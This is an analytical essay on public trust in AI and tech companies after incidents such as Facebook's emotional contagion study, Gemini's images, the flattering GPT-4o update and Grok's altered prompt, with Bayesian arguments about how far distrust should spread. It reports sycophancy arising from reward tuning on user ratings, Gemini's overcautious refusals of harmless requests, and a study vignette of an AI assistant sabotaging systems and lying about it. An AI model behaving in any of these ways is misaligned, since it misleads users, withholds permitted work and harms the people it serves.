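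A third idea is the social amplification of risk. Roger Kasperson, Slovic and colleagues argued in 1988 that as news of an event spreads, journalists, campaigners, officials and friends can strengthen or weaken the public's response, and that this response can do more damage than the event did. Facebook's emotional contagion experiment, described below, is a good example. *Unexpected expectations* (Hallinan, Brubaker and Fiesler, 2019) found that the word "manipulation" appeared once in the paper reporting the experiment and never in the press release, but constantly in the headlines, articles and readers' comments.

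Social amplification has the weakest support as a theory. It usefully lists things that can affect a reaction, but it doesn't predict which events will cause an uproar, and almost any reaction fits it afterwards. Calling a reaction "amplified" also assumes that somebody knows how large it should have been.

People often say that trust is lost faster than it is gained. In 1993 Slovic asked 103 students how news items about a nuclear plant would affect their trust in its managers, and bad news generally had more effect than good news. In 2004 Wouter Poortinga and Nick Pidgeon found the same imbalance in a British survey about genetically modified food, but people's existing attitudes affected how they took each item. Both studies asked people to predict their reactions, and they may react differently to real news.

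This imbalance can be reasonable. Honest and dishonest companies both behave well most of the time, so one more good day is weak evidence of which kind a company is, whereas a proven lie is strong evidence. The imbalance is less justified for ordinary mistakes. Maurice Schweitzer, John Hershey and Eric Bradlow (2006) had people play a repeated game in which they could entrust money to a partner. Trust recovered after a partner let them down and then behaved well for several rounds, but never fully recovered if the partner had also lied.

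### Facebook's emotional contagion experiment

For a week in January 2012, Facebook ran an experiment on 689,003 users without telling them. Adam Kramer, a Facebook data scientist, and two academic colleagues wanted to know whether the emotions in friends' posts affect readers. Software counted a post as positive or negative if it contained at least one positive or negative word. It then left some positive posts out of one group's feeds and some negative posts out of another's. Each user in these groups had a fixed chance, between 10% and 90%, of missing any post of the type being withheld when the feed loaded. Two control groups lost a comparable number of posts at random.

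The journal *PNAS* published the results in June 2014. People who saw fewer positive posts used fewer positive words themselves, by 0.1 percentage points, or 0.02 standard deviations. A randomly chosen person from this group would have written less positively than a randomly chosen person from its control group about 50.6% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Kramer described the effect as "one fewer emotional word, per thousand words" in a post that SmartCompany reprinted in full. Participants wrote about 200 words each that week, so at this rate the average person would take five weeks to write one fewer positive word.

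The reaction was far larger. In a poll of *Guardian* readers that Hallinan and colleagues cite, 84% said they had lost trust in Facebook and 66% were considering closing their accounts. Newspaper readers who choose to answer a poll may be unusually angry, and Facebook's monthly users still rose from 1.32 billion in June 2014 to 1.39 billion in December. Hallinan and colleagues also analysed 2,790 comments on 20 news articles. Some commenters were unconcerned. One wrote that "manipulating a mood is the ability to manipulate a mind", and others feared that Facebook could swing elections or drive depressed users to suicide.

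Facebook did secretly alter what people saw, as one folk theory held, but an effect of one word in a thousand doesn't support the theory that it could control their minds. However, the published averages can't rule out a larger effect on a few vulnerable people, and the experiment lasted only a week.

Many of the objections did not depend on the size of the effect. Bit by Bit's *Emotional Contagion* points out that participants had not consented and that no third party had overseen the ethics of the study. In July 2014 the journal's editor wrote in Verma's *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* that Facebook, as a private company, had no obligation to follow the US government's rules on consent, but that its practices may not have fully met the principles behind them. In *Untangling research and practice*, danah boyd argues that the public was upset because of a growing discomfort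 with "big data" in general, which the debate about consent missed. The comments partly support boyd, because some people objected to any experiment on Facebook, or to the feed having an algorithm at all.

Facebook mostly apologised for how it had explained the study. Its chief operating officer, Sheryl Sandberg, called the experiment "poorly communicated", according to Fortune (2014). Kramer went a little further, writing that the benefits of the research may not have justified the anxiety. Facebook conceded more in October, when its chief technology officer wrote in *Research at Facebook* (Schroepfer, 2014) that the company should have considered non-experimental ways to study the question and had more senior people review the study. He announced a review panel for research on sensitive subjects such as emotions.

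### Gemini's pictures of people

In February 2024, Google's Gemini produced pictures of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and apparently refused to draw white people (Gizmodo, 2024). Google turned off Gemini's ability to generate pictures of people about three weeks after launching it. In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Raghavan (2024), a senior vice president at Google, attributed the errors to two faults. Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, so that a request for football players would not produce only one ethnicity, but had not allowed for requests where a range made no sense. The model had also become more cautious than Google intended and refused harmless requests.

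According to the folk theory that spread, the pictures came from Google's politics. Maginative's *Google Apologizes and Explains What Went Wrong with Gemini's Embarassing Image Generation* reports that critics accused Google of having a "pro-diversity bias" in its culture, while others saw a well-meant attempt that failed. Raghavan's account partly supports the critics, since Google had deliberately tuned the feature towards diversity. It doesn't support the stronger claim that Google wanted to falsify history, and it is hard to see what Google would gain from pictures of Black Nazis.

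Raghavan's second cause, that the model had become too cautious, does not fully explain why the complaints were about white people. If caution were the only problem, the model should have refused to draw Black people about as often as white people. It may have learned to treat requests that mentioned white people as sensitive, which would be a bias against a group even if nobody had wanted it. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, was blunter than Raghavan, telling staff in a note that some responses had "offended our users and shown bias" (Michigan Public, 2024).

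Raghavan also stressed that the feature was separate from Google Search and from the company's underlying AI models. If so, the pictures are weak evidence of whether search results are slanted. They are better evidence about Google's testing, which missed a fault that users found within weeks.

### The flattering ChatGPT update

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model it used in ChatGPT. The update made the model flatter users excessively, and OpenAI later said that the model had also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI changed the system prompt that Sunday night to limit the damage and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

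OpenAI admitted in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explained that the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and several other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It had not tested specifically for flattery before release. Users in a small trial liked the new version, but some expert testers felt that something was slightly off. OpenAI released it on the strength of the users' response, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

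The folk theory in this case was that OpenAI wanted to get people hooked. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one user complained that ChatGPT was calling people brilliant and even divine, and wrote "That's manipulation". Platformer warned more generally that companies might tune flattery to keep people talking and show them more advertisements. OpenAI's account partly supports this theory. The company trained the model on what users liked and then let users' approval outweigh its testers' doubts, but the account contains no sign that anyone had planned the flattery.

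The quick reversal is weaker evidence of innocence than it seems, since a company that had planned the flattery would also have withdrawn it after so much mockery. The admission about the testers is more persuasive because it made OpenAI look worse, and outsiders would probably never have found out otherwise. But the whole explanation comes from OpenAI, which called its analysis of the cause an "early assessment".

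### Grok and South Africa

On 14 May 2025, a baseball podcast asked Grok about a player's statistics. Grok answered, then began discussing attacks on white farmers in South Africa. For several hours it raised the same subject with many other users. 404 Media asked two computer scientists for an explanation before xAI had given one (*Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?*). Matthew Guzdial of the University of Alberta suspected that someone had added text to the prompt. He argued that retraining the model would have taken much longer and would have affected only relevant questions, whereas Grok was raising the subject in reply to unrelated ones. Mark Riedl of Georgia Tech also pointed to the prompt, but thought a botched round of fine-tuning could have had a similar effect.

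Guzdial's reasoning held up, since xAI confirmed that someone had changed the prompt. xAI did not name the person, but said in a statement, which VentureBeat quotes in full, that they had bypassed its review process. Besides publishing Grok's prompts, xAI promised to stop employees from changing them without review and to have staff monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

Many people suspected Musk, who had often made similar claims about South Africa. Platformer also reports that in February 2025 a change to the prompt briefly stopped Grok from naming Musk or Donald Trump as prominent spreaders of misinformation. xAI blamed that change on an employee who had come from OpenAI. The folk theory that someone with access to Grok had steered it politically was therefore correct, and this had happened twice in about three months. It remains unknown whether Musk was involved. The subject suggests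 he was, but an employee who wanted to please or embarrass him might have chosen the same one.

### How much to change one's mind

The replies about South Africa were much better evidence of steering than an ordinary screenshot of a slanted answer. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, shows why. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that a chatbot's owner steers its political answers, meaning that the owner has ordered it to favour a particular view. The rule for revising that belief is:

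new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the owner steers) / (chance of the evidence if not)

A 10% chance is the same as odds of 1 to 9. The other figures in this example are also invented for illustration.

| Evidence | Chance if the owner steers | Chance if not | Ratio | New belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A slanted answer in a viral screenshot | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 14% |
| The same off-topic political message in many unrelated replies | 0.5 | 0.01 | 50 | 85% |

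A viral screenshot of a slanted reply is very likely if the owner deliberately slants the chatbot, but it is also likely if the owner doesn't. Suppose a chatbot writes a billion replies a day, and one in ten million is badly slanted by accident. That would produce 100 such replies a day, and only one has to reach somebody with a large following. If a viral screenshot is 1.5 times as likely with deliberate slanting as without it, seeing one multiplies the odds of deliberate slanting by just 1.5.

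If the owner steers the chatbot, the off-topic replies are less likely than the screenshot, because a careful owner would avoid anything so obvious. They are still far stronger evidence of steering, because almost nothing else would cause them. People who ask only whether an incident fits their theory will miss this difference, because both incidents fit.

The result depends heavily on the 0.01, which has to cover every other explanation, including a failed round of fine-tuning and an employee acting alone. If those explanations together made such replies 5% likely, the new belief would be 53%. xAI itself said that an employee acting alone was behind Grok's replies. A reader should therefore have been much less sure that Musk had ordered the change than that someone at xAI had made it.

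Applying the rule again for every new screenshot would also be a mistake. Ten screenshots, each multiplying the odds by 1.5, would raise the belief from 10% to about 86%, slightly more than the off-topic replies did. But this calculation treats the screenshots as independent evidence. Once people start sharing examples of a chatbot's slant, others look for more, and if the chatbot has millions of users, they will find some whether or not anyone is steering it. The tenth screenshot therefore adds almost no evidence unless it shows something the first nine did not.

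### What publicity leaves out

Subtle failures rarely get the publicity that striking ones do. The problem with Gemini's pictures was obvious at a glance, but a similar tilt in its choice of historical examples might have gone unnoticed for years. Users in OpenAI's trial liked the flattering version, so OpenAI might never have had to withdraw it if the flattery had been a little less absurd.

The Facebook experiment became public only because the researchers published it, more than two years after running it. Facebook was constantly testing other changes to its feeds, and users had no way to find out about most of them. This kind of publicity punishes companies for being open, and a company could respond by reviewing its research more carefully or by no longer publishing it. Schroepfer announced more careful review and said that Facebook would keep publishing, but outsiders can't easily count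 the studies a company doesn't publish.

Hearing nothing about subtle bias is weak evidence that there isn't any. Suppose someone thinks there is a 30% chance that a chatbot has a subtle slant. If it has one, the chance that a report of it makes the news within a year is 5%. If it doesn't, the chance of a false report in that time is 2%. After a year without any report, their estimate should fall only from 30% to about 29%.

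The absence of reports is much stronger evidence against blatant steering than against subtle steering. If a chatbot inserted politics into unrelated answers as Grok did, users would almost certainly have noticed. Suppose the chance of a report is 99% if this happens and zero if it doesn't. Someone who initially thought it 10% likely should lower that to about 0.1% after hearing no reports. A user who has heard of no scandal can reasonably conclude that a popular chatbot isn't behaving like Grok in May 2025, but should hardly change their view of whether it quietly prefers certain sources. Few participants in the eight-week persuasion experiment seemed to notice the covert argument, and steering of that kind would not make the news.

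### Measuring what the news does to trust

To measure how an incident affects trust in a chatbot, researchers would need to survey people before and after the incident, and ideally also ask about another chatbot that had no scandal at the time. None of the studies cited here did this for any of the four incidents. Morning Consult found that net trust in xAI fell by 5.5 points in a year, but that period is too long to isolate the effect of an incident that lasted a few hours in May 2025.

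The nearest evidence concerns Facebook. Schechter and Bravo-Lillo (2014), in *Using Ethical-Response Surveys to Identify Sources of Disapproval and Concern*, surveyed 3,539 American online workers between 2 and 4 July 2014, while the story was still in the news. They described the experiment without saying that it had happened, and at the end asked whether respondents had already heard of it. Of those who had heard of it, 47% said the researchers should not be allowed to proceed, compared with 23% of those who had not.

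Some of this gap could arise because people who dislike research in general paid more attention to the story. Schechter and Bravo-Lillo also asked everyone to judge four other experiments. On the two most controversial ones, people who knew about the Facebook study were only about six percentage points more likely to disapprove, so a general dislike of research explains perhaps a quarter of the 24-point gap. The rest could be due to the coverage, but people who already disliked Facebook may have followed the story more closely. Those who had read about it may also have known that the participants never consented, which the survey's description left out.

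People who had not heard of the study found it no worse than some university research. When they read the description closest to the real experiment, 24% wanted to stop it, compared with 29% for a study that sent students fake emails to trick them into revealing their passwords. Replacing "Facebook" with "Twitter" lowered disapproval from 24% to 16%, and adding a promise not to use the findings for advertising raised it to 32%. Neither difference was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons, so they are only weak evidence that a company's reputation matters and that reassurance can backfire.

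*The Impact of Learning about AI Advancements on Trust* (Nikolova and Angrisani, 2025) reports an experiment run with 1,491 US adults in March and April 2024. Half read three short texts about advances in AI, and half read about other scientific advances in the same three fields. Everyone then rated how much they trusted each advance. Trust was lower for AI in every field, by 0.75 standard deviations in language, 0.23 in medicine and 1.22 in dating.

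Nikolova and Angrisani write that learning about AI advances "decreases trust", but they compared trust in those advances with trust in other science. They did not measure trust before people read the texts, so the news could have raised trust in AI and still left it below trust in the other science. The texts also differed in more than whether they involved AI. In the dating condition, one group read about chatbots such as Replika as romantic partners, and the other read about the role of hormones and brain chemistry in love. Unsurprisingly, people trusted the second more. None of the texts reported a scandal, so the experiment can't show how the four incidents affected trust.

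Self-driving cars offer better evidence of how the public reacts to a failure of AI. The American Automobile Association regularly asks US drivers whether they would be afraid to ride in a fully self-driving car. The share who said yes fell from 78% in early 2017 to 63% late that year. In March 2018 one of Uber's test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona, and the next month the share was 73%. It was still 71% in January 2019, which fits the idea that trust returns slowly. But the share had already moved by 15 points during 2017, so comparing surveys from before and after the crash can't show how much of the 10-point rise the crash caused.

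## When distrust of one chatbot spreads to others

The American Automobile Association asked drivers about self-driving cars in general, not about Uber's. If Uber's 2018 crash did make them more afraid, they were judging every company's cars by the failure of one. Distrust of one chatbot could spread to others in the same way. Grok's replies about South Africa came from a change to Grok's own prompt, but someone who read about them might have begun to wonder whether to trust ChatGPT.

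Several experiments have found that people generalize from one AI's failure to other AIs more readily than from one person's failure to other people. Whether they generalize too far depends on how alike the AI systems are.

### From one algorithm to another

The main evidence comes from Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2023). *Algorithmic Transference* reports 13 experiments with 3,724 people on failures in American public services. One experiment used an adapted news story about Tammy Dobbs, a woman with cerebral palsy whose home care Arkansas had cut from 56 hours a week to 32. Some participants read that an algorithm had made the decision, and others that a person had. They then rated from 1 to 7 how likely it was that another algorithm, or another person, would get disability benefits wrong in Kentucky. Two similar experiments used articles about other benefits.

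| Participants | Another algorithm would fail | Another person would fail | Gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 205 online workers | 5.32 | 4.84 | 0.36 |
| 300 people representative of the US | 4.81 | 4.30 | 0.35 |
| 202 people who worked or had trained in technology | 5.30 | 4.78 | 0.34 |

Longoni and colleagues call this gap algorithmic transference. It is modest, at 0.35 standard deviations. If we randomly picked one participant who read about an algorithm and one who read about a person, the first would give the higher rating about 60% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no gap.

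The technology workers showed the same gap as everyone else, so general knowledge of computers doesn't seem to prevent it. A further experiment with 502 people included a 16-question quiz about AI and algorithms. People who scored well showed as much transference as people who scored badly. But a general quiz can't measure the most useful knowledge here, which is whether two agencies use related software.

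The researchers attribute this to people thinking algorithms are all much the same. The 502 participants rated algorithms that do this kind of work as more alike than people who do it (5.60 against 4.46 out of seven). Statistically, these ratings accounted for 0.48 of the 0.67-point gap in expected failure. But participants rated similarity after predicting the failure, so some may have been justifying their earlier answer.

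A test with 403 people avoided this problem by changing the belief directly. Some participants read that states use different contractors, whose algorithms "share very few similarities". Their expectation that another algorithm would fail dropped from 5.28 to 4.64, not significantly different from the 4.45 for another person. Longoni and colleagues argue that this message would not have helped if people just disliked algorithms. The argument is good, but the message came close to giving participants the answer.

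Transference also disappeared when the second algorithm only assisted a person who made the final decision. This result is weaker support for the similarity explanation, because people can reasonably expect any system to make fewer mistakes when a human checks it.

A more serious weakness is that everyone in these experiments read about a failure. Without a comparison group that didn't, the researchers couldn't measure how much the news changed anyone's mind. If participants already expected algorithms to make more mistakes than officials, that would explain some of the gap. In several experiments the researchers told everyone that 35% to 40% of benefit calculations are wrong, but they didn't give separate figures for algorithms and people.

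*Once One Fails, All Are Suspect* (2026) reports the same pattern in four more experiments but attributes it instead to people's belief that AI is inflexible and can't learn from its errors. That belief would explain why people expect one system to repeat a mistake. But unless they also think both systems started with the same fault, it wouldn't explain why they expect a different system to make that mistake. The two explanations therefore probably work together.

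Distrust that spreads in this way could cost people money. After reading about an algorithm's failure, participants said they would be half a point less likely, on a seven-point scale, to apply for disability benefits that an algorithm calculated. Among parents considering family benefits, the difference was a full point. Expecting mistakes accounted for only 25% to 30% of these differences, so most of the reluctance had another source, perhaps a dislike of software making decisions about income they depend on.

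### When an assistant misbehaves

Complaints about chatbots often concern bad conduct rather than calculation errors. In *The AI Double Standard*, Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2025) studied moral spillover, where a judgement of one individual's conduct affects judgements of others. They asked 720 people to read about an office assistant that was either a chatbot or a human. In one version, the assistant deliberately downloaded malicious software and used the damage as an excuse for falling behind. In the other, it followed normal procedure, which provided a comparison that the benefits experiments lacked.

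The sabotage made people think worse of assistants in general, whether human or chatbot. On a seven-point scale of how likely each group was to act immorally, ratings rose from 2.74 to 3.93 for chatbot assistants and from 2.67 to 3.49 for human assistants. The difference between these increases was not statistically significant.

A second experiment, with 684 people, gave the assistant a name, Ezal, and asked about all AIs and all humans.

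| Likelihood of acting immorally (1 to 7) | After normal conduct | After sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| AIs in general, when Ezal was an AI | 2.51 | 3.61 |
| Humans in general, when Ezal was human | 4.05 | 4.15 |

People also became less willing to credit AIs with good conduct or to treat them with moral concern, while their views of humanity barely changed. Since the first experiment, the researchers had changed the name and the breadth of the groups, and they now had everyone rate both AIs and humans, so they can't tell which change protected humanity's reputation.

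Manoli and colleagues conclude that people judge AIs more harshly than humans. Ratings of AIs did worsen more after the sabotage, but people still thought AIs less likely than humans to act immorally. The larger change may also be reasonable, because people already know that some humans sabotage their colleagues, while an AI that damaged its employer's computers to get out of work would show them something new about what AIs can do.

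Ezal the AI also received most of the blame. Its rating rose by 2.79 points, while the rating of AIs in general rose by 1.10, about two fifths as much.

### Grok's reputation

Real chatbots have owners and reputations, which makes it easier to blame one without blaming the rest. The polling company YouGov surveys UK adults every day about AI brands and scores each brand from −100 to +100. Grok scored −22.4 for general impression, compared with an average of −1.2 for AI brands, and −20.7 for being worth recommending, compared with −2.2. If distrust spread evenly across the industry, the scores would be much closer together.

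These figures can't show that Grok's scandals caused its poor reputation. YouGov leaves open whether the reason is Elon Musk, the controversies or both, and gives no scores from before and after any incident. The figures also can't show that the other brands were unaffected, since their average might have been higher without Grok. In the United States, Morning Consult's average net trust in ten AI brands rose between January and October 2025, a period that included the South Africa replies. Something else could have raised trust and hidden some damage, but the incident didn't cause a lasting collapse in trust across the industry.

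One of the experiments by Longoni and colleagues suggests that distrust might spread less when people attribute a failure to a brand rather than an algorithm. They told 299 people about a failure by an algorithm, a person or a brand, and asked how likely another of the same kind was to fail. The average rating was 5.14 for another algorithm, 4.46 for another person and 4.21 for another brand. Someone who blames Grok for a failure may therefore distrust other chatbots less than someone who blames AI in general.

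Participants in these experiments knew little about the algorithms except that they were algorithms. All were anonymous apart from Ezal, which had a name but no history. The experiments may therefore exaggerate how far distrust spreads between famous chatbots, at least among people who can tell them apart. The experiments may be more realistic for the many people who have no opinion of particular AI brands.

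### From one task to another

Distrust of a chatbot's conduct can also spread to its accuracy. Grok scored −19.6 on YouGov's measure of perceived accuracy, compared with −3.6 for the industry, although the controversies YouGov lists are mainly about deepfakes and offensive content. Some respondents may have inferred from Grok's conduct that its facts were wrong too, while others may have noticed errors themselves.

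In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) studied how beliefs about an AI's accuracy carry over between tasks. They had 240 people use one simulated AI, whose accuracy varied by task, to check grammar, plan trips and answer questions about images. For every 10 percentage points higher that people estimated the AI's accuracy at the end of one task, their starting estimate for the next was 3 to 4 points higher. They then revised their beliefs at about half the speed implied by Bayes' rule, so impressions from an earlier task were slow to fade even when they didn't fit the new one.

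Biswas and colleagues say that rational users would reset their beliefs for each new task. That seems too strict, because an AI that is bad at grammar may well be badly made in other ways. People made a clearer mistake in *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), where they expected an AI's abilities to be closely correlated even after seeing evidence to the contrary.

People also judge an AI's overall ability by what humans find difficult. If a person can't add two small numbers, we assume they can't do calculus. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, use the term "human projection" for applying this reasoning to AI. They tested ChatGPT 3.5 on 414 school maths problems and found that a problem's difficulty for humans did not predict whether ChatGPT got it right. Current models would solve nearly all such problems, but the experiment was about how people reason.

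The 911 people who predicted ChatGPT's performance were about right on average, expecting 80% correct answers when the true figure was 82%. But they expected about 90% on the easiest problems and 65% on the hardest, although ChatGPT's reliability did not differ between them. This is the opposite of the error described earlier, in which people failed to distinguish history questions from tax questions.

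Participants then revised a prediction after seeing whether ChatGPT had solved one other problem. The regression implies that a failure on an easy problem lowered their estimate by about five percentage points more than a failure on a hard one. A success on a hard problem raised it by about 13 points more than a success on an easy one. Projection can therefore spread both trust and distrust too far.

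The same thing happened with a real chatbot for parents called Dewey. Dreyfuss and Raux showed 905 current or expecting parents some of its useless answers. To illustrate the design, they imagine a parent who asks which brand of car seat to buy. One useless answer explains where in the car to install the seat, and another recommends baby food. The first is a more plausible way for a person to misunderstand the question.

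Parents who saw the stranger kind of mistake lost more trust, and 39% of them asked for a link to Dewey, compared with 49% of those who saw the more human kind. Only 1.3% and 3.3%, respectively, went on to use it. These are only about 6 and 15 people, so the effect on link requests is much better established than the effect on use.

*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) found less sign of projection when money was at stake. The researchers showed 577 people ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams. One, three or five of the attempts failed, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants then bid to use the tool on new diagrams, where they would earn 50 cents for each success. The average bid was 23 cents after failures on easy diagrams and 25 cents after failures on hard ones, a difference that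 could be due to chance.

The number of attempts people saw may explain the conflict with the maths experiment. Someone who has seen one failure has to guess what it means, whereas someone who has seen ten attempts in order of difficulty can spot the pattern. Reading a news story about a chatbot is more like seeing a single failure.

If anything, these participants also reacted too little to the failures. Going from one failure in ten to five in ten should have cut the value of using the tool by 20 cents, if those rates had continued. Bids fell by only six cents, from 27 to 21. Participants had to write their own prompts, so they may have had reasons to discount what they had seen. Still, the result suggests that people don't always overreact to an AI's mistakes.

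### How to tell when distrust has spread too far

These experiments compare reactions to AI with reactions to humans, and people might generalise more from AI because AIs really are more alike. The results therefore don't establish that people distrust other AIs too much after one fails, although the full title of *Algorithmic Transference* uses the word "overgeneralize".

Suppose that two chatbots, A and B, each have the same chance *p* of a particular flaw. Let *r* be the correlation between them, which is 0 if the flaw in one has nothing to do with the flaw in the other, and 1 if they always have it or lack it together. The chance that both have the flaw is *p*² + *rp*(1 − *p*). Dividing by *p*, the chance that A has it, gives the chance that B has it once we know that A does:

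P(B flawed | A flawed) = p + r(1 − p)

If each chatbot has a 20% chance of the flaw, the results are:

| Correlation (*r*) | Chance that B is flawed, once A is known to be |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20% |
| 0.5 | 60% |
| 1 | 100% |

The news about A justifies an increase of *r*(1 − *p*) in the suspicion of B. Distrust is overgeneralised if it rises by more than that. A researcher could test for this by asking people how likely B is to have the flaw, telling them about A, and asking again. The answers imply a value for *r*:

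implied r = (new estimate − old estimate) / (1 − old estimate)

Someone who goes from 20% to 50% is treating *r* as about 0.38. Whether that is too high depends on a fact about chatbots that researchers can't learn by surveying users.

People can generalise more from an AI's failure than from a person's and still generalise too little. Suppose one official's failure raises their estimate of the chance that another official will fail from 20% to 28%, while one algorithm's failure raises their estimate for another algorithm from 20% to 44%. They are treating *r* as 0.1 for officials and 0.3 for algorithms. If the true figure for algorithms is 0.5, their estimate for another algorithm should have risen to 60%.

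Longoni and colleagues note that American agencies either buy systems from various contractors or build their own, which is a reason to think the real correlation is low. But software is easy to copy, so Kentucky could be running the same program as Arkansas, while it has almost certainly not hired the same official. A participant who knew nothing about either state's suppliers therefore had some reason to worry more about the algorithm than about the official. The researchers asked for ratings from 1 to 7, and only after the news, so their data can't give an implied *r* to compare with the real one.

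### How alike chatbots are

The value of *r* depends on the flaw, so the same two chatbots can be nearly unrelated in one respect and almost identical in another.

The correlation *r* should be low for a changed system prompt, since ChatGPT's instructions stayed the same when somebody at xAI altered Grok's. None of the studies cited here measures it, but a reasonable user would probably put it a little above zero, because the incident is also evidence of how often such changes happen.

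Suppose a user thinks it equally likely that 10% or 30% of AI companies would let this happen. Their estimate for any one company is then 20%. Learning that it happened at xAI makes the higher figure three times as likely as the lower one, so their estimate for another company should rise to 25%, which corresponds to an *r* of about 0.06. A user who decided that every chatbot was probably under secret political orders would be generalizing far too much.

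If a slant comes from training text, *r* should be high. Ceron and colleagues found nearly the same political stances in different developers' pretraining texts, and American raters saw a slant in nearly all the models they judged. Neither finding gives a value for *r*, but if it were 0.8, finding the slant in one chatbot would raise the chance of finding it in another from 20% to 84%. The correlation is still below 1 because fine-tuning can reduce a slant or add a new one, as it did with Qwen's answers about China.

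Research on factual questions also shows that models from different companies resemble one another. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the mistakes of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. On another set, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. When both were wrong, one model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer more than 99% of the time, although neither company had announced any connection between them.

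These percentages cover only questions that both models got wrong, so they show that models share particular misconceptions but don't measure the chance that B is wrong when A is. They also don't concern politics, so they support a high *r* for political slant only indirectly.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports an even stronger resemblance. When models failed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. If 15 models each had an 80% chance of being right and made their mistakes independently, the majority would be right more than 99% of the time. Many users check a legal answer with a second chatbot. When the first answer is wrong, the second chatbot will therefore often repeat the mistake, and the user will feel reassured.

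Shared judgements can also harm people who never use a chatbot. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers who each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If the employers had ranked applicants at random, only 0.3% would have received no interviews. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% received none. Some of those applicants presumably suited the job badly and deserved no interviews. But an applicant whom one model has underrated has good reason to worry that the next employer's model will underrate them too.

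Algorithmic transference seems to be driven by the belief that AIs are more alike than people, which is partly right. Kim and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Wenger and Kenett, who found that different models' responses to creative tasks resembled each other much more than different people's did. The Decoder's *The curse of knowledge means smarter AI models aren't better at understanding* reports that when models estimated how hard exam questions were for students, their estimates agreed with each other more than with the human data. Telling people that AI systems have little in common removed transference in the benefits experiment, but a message like that would mislead people if it were about flaws of this kind.

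Some incidents combine a flaw that many chatbots share with one specific to a single chatbot. OpenAI's April 2025 update, which made ChatGPT more flattering, came from decisions that other companies did not make, but Cheng and colleagues found flattery across the 11 models they tested. Someone who read about the update had good reason to suspect that a rival chatbot would take their side too easily, but much less reason to expect it to call them divine.

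## How distrust of chatbots can be exploited

Distrust can spread from one chatbot to another after a real failure, but it can also begin with someone who wants people to stop trusting a chatbot. A politician, a campaigner or a rival company can accuse a chatbot of bias whether or not it is biased. Distrust is exploitable if an interested party can raise or redirect it without regard to whether the system deserves it. The case for worrying about this has four premises:

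1. It is cheap to make people distrust a chatbot.
2. The claims that do so work whether or not they are true.
3. Somebody gains from the distrust.
4. People who accept the claims end up with less accurate beliefs.

If accusations of chatbot bias are easy to make, effective and profitable, people would have the means and the motive to spread unwarranted distrust. Whether listeners end up worse informed is a separate question and harder to answer.

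### What a short notice did

The best evidence is an experiment by Matthew DiGiuseppe and Joshua Robison of Leiden University, described in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*. In December 2025 and January 2026, they showed Americans six pairs of statements about the economy. Each pair contained the consensus view among academic economists and a common misconception, such as that rent control improves the supply and quality of affordable housing, or that tax cuts pay for themselves. In the initial sample, 93% held at least one misconception. The 2,144 people in the experiment each discussed one of their misconceptions with ChatGPT for three rounds. The researchers had told ChatGPT to argue for the economists' view as persuasively as it could without making anything up.

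Before the conversation, a quarter of the respondents saw a blank waiting screen and a quarter read that no AI system is perfectly neutral. The other half read a notice of fewer than 100 words, which warned Republicans that ChatGPT's training data leaned left and Democrats that it leaned right. For half of this group, the notice also described the politics of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and showed a photograph of him with Donald Trump or the Democrat Nancy Pelosi.

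| What respondents saw first | Fall in agreement with the misconception (0 to 4 scale) | Persuasion lost |
|---|---|---|
| Blank screen | 1.20 | – |
| General notice about bias | No detectable difference from the blank screen | – |
| Notice of bias towards the other party | 0.93 | 23% |
| The same notice with Altman's politics | 0.86 | 28% |

The 95% interval for the 28% loss runs from 16% to 40%. The share of people who completely reversed their view fell from 34.4% with the blank screen to 22.1% with the longer notice.

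The 28% may be an underestimate. DiGiuseppe and Robison selected people who had just agreed with a misconception, and some of them would probably have agreed less strongly the second time even without a conversation. If that drop accounts for 0.20 of the 1.20 points, ChatGPT moved people by one point, and the longer notice reduced that effect by 34%.

People who had read the longer notice also wrote more and argued more, and they were no more dismissive, so they hadn't simply stopped listening. DiGiuseppe and Robison interpret this as partisans defending their side. But they used an AI model to compare the transcripts, and their definition of "argumentative" included demanding justification, so a careful sceptic would also have scored high.

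The longer notice lowered general trust in chatbots by only 0.10 standard deviations. It lowered people's willingness to use ChatGPT again to challenge their opinions by twice as much. The second drop may matter more, because someone who stops asking for opposing arguments will also miss the good ones.

### Does the accusation have to be true?

The two versions of the notice come close to a direct test. ChatGPT's training data can't lean towards both parties, yet both versions worked. The estimated effect was larger among Democrats, although that difference could easily be due to chance. Democrats had read the version with less evidence behind it, since most tests find that leading models lean left.

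The longer notice also shows that an accuser needs to invent very little. Democrats read that Altman had given $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund, and Republicans read that he had given $200,000 to help re-elect Joe Biden. The researchers used only factual statements about him and authentic photographs. An accuser can present him as an opponent of either party by choosing which donation to mention. However, these details may have had no additional effect, since the difference between 23% and 28% could easily be due to chance.

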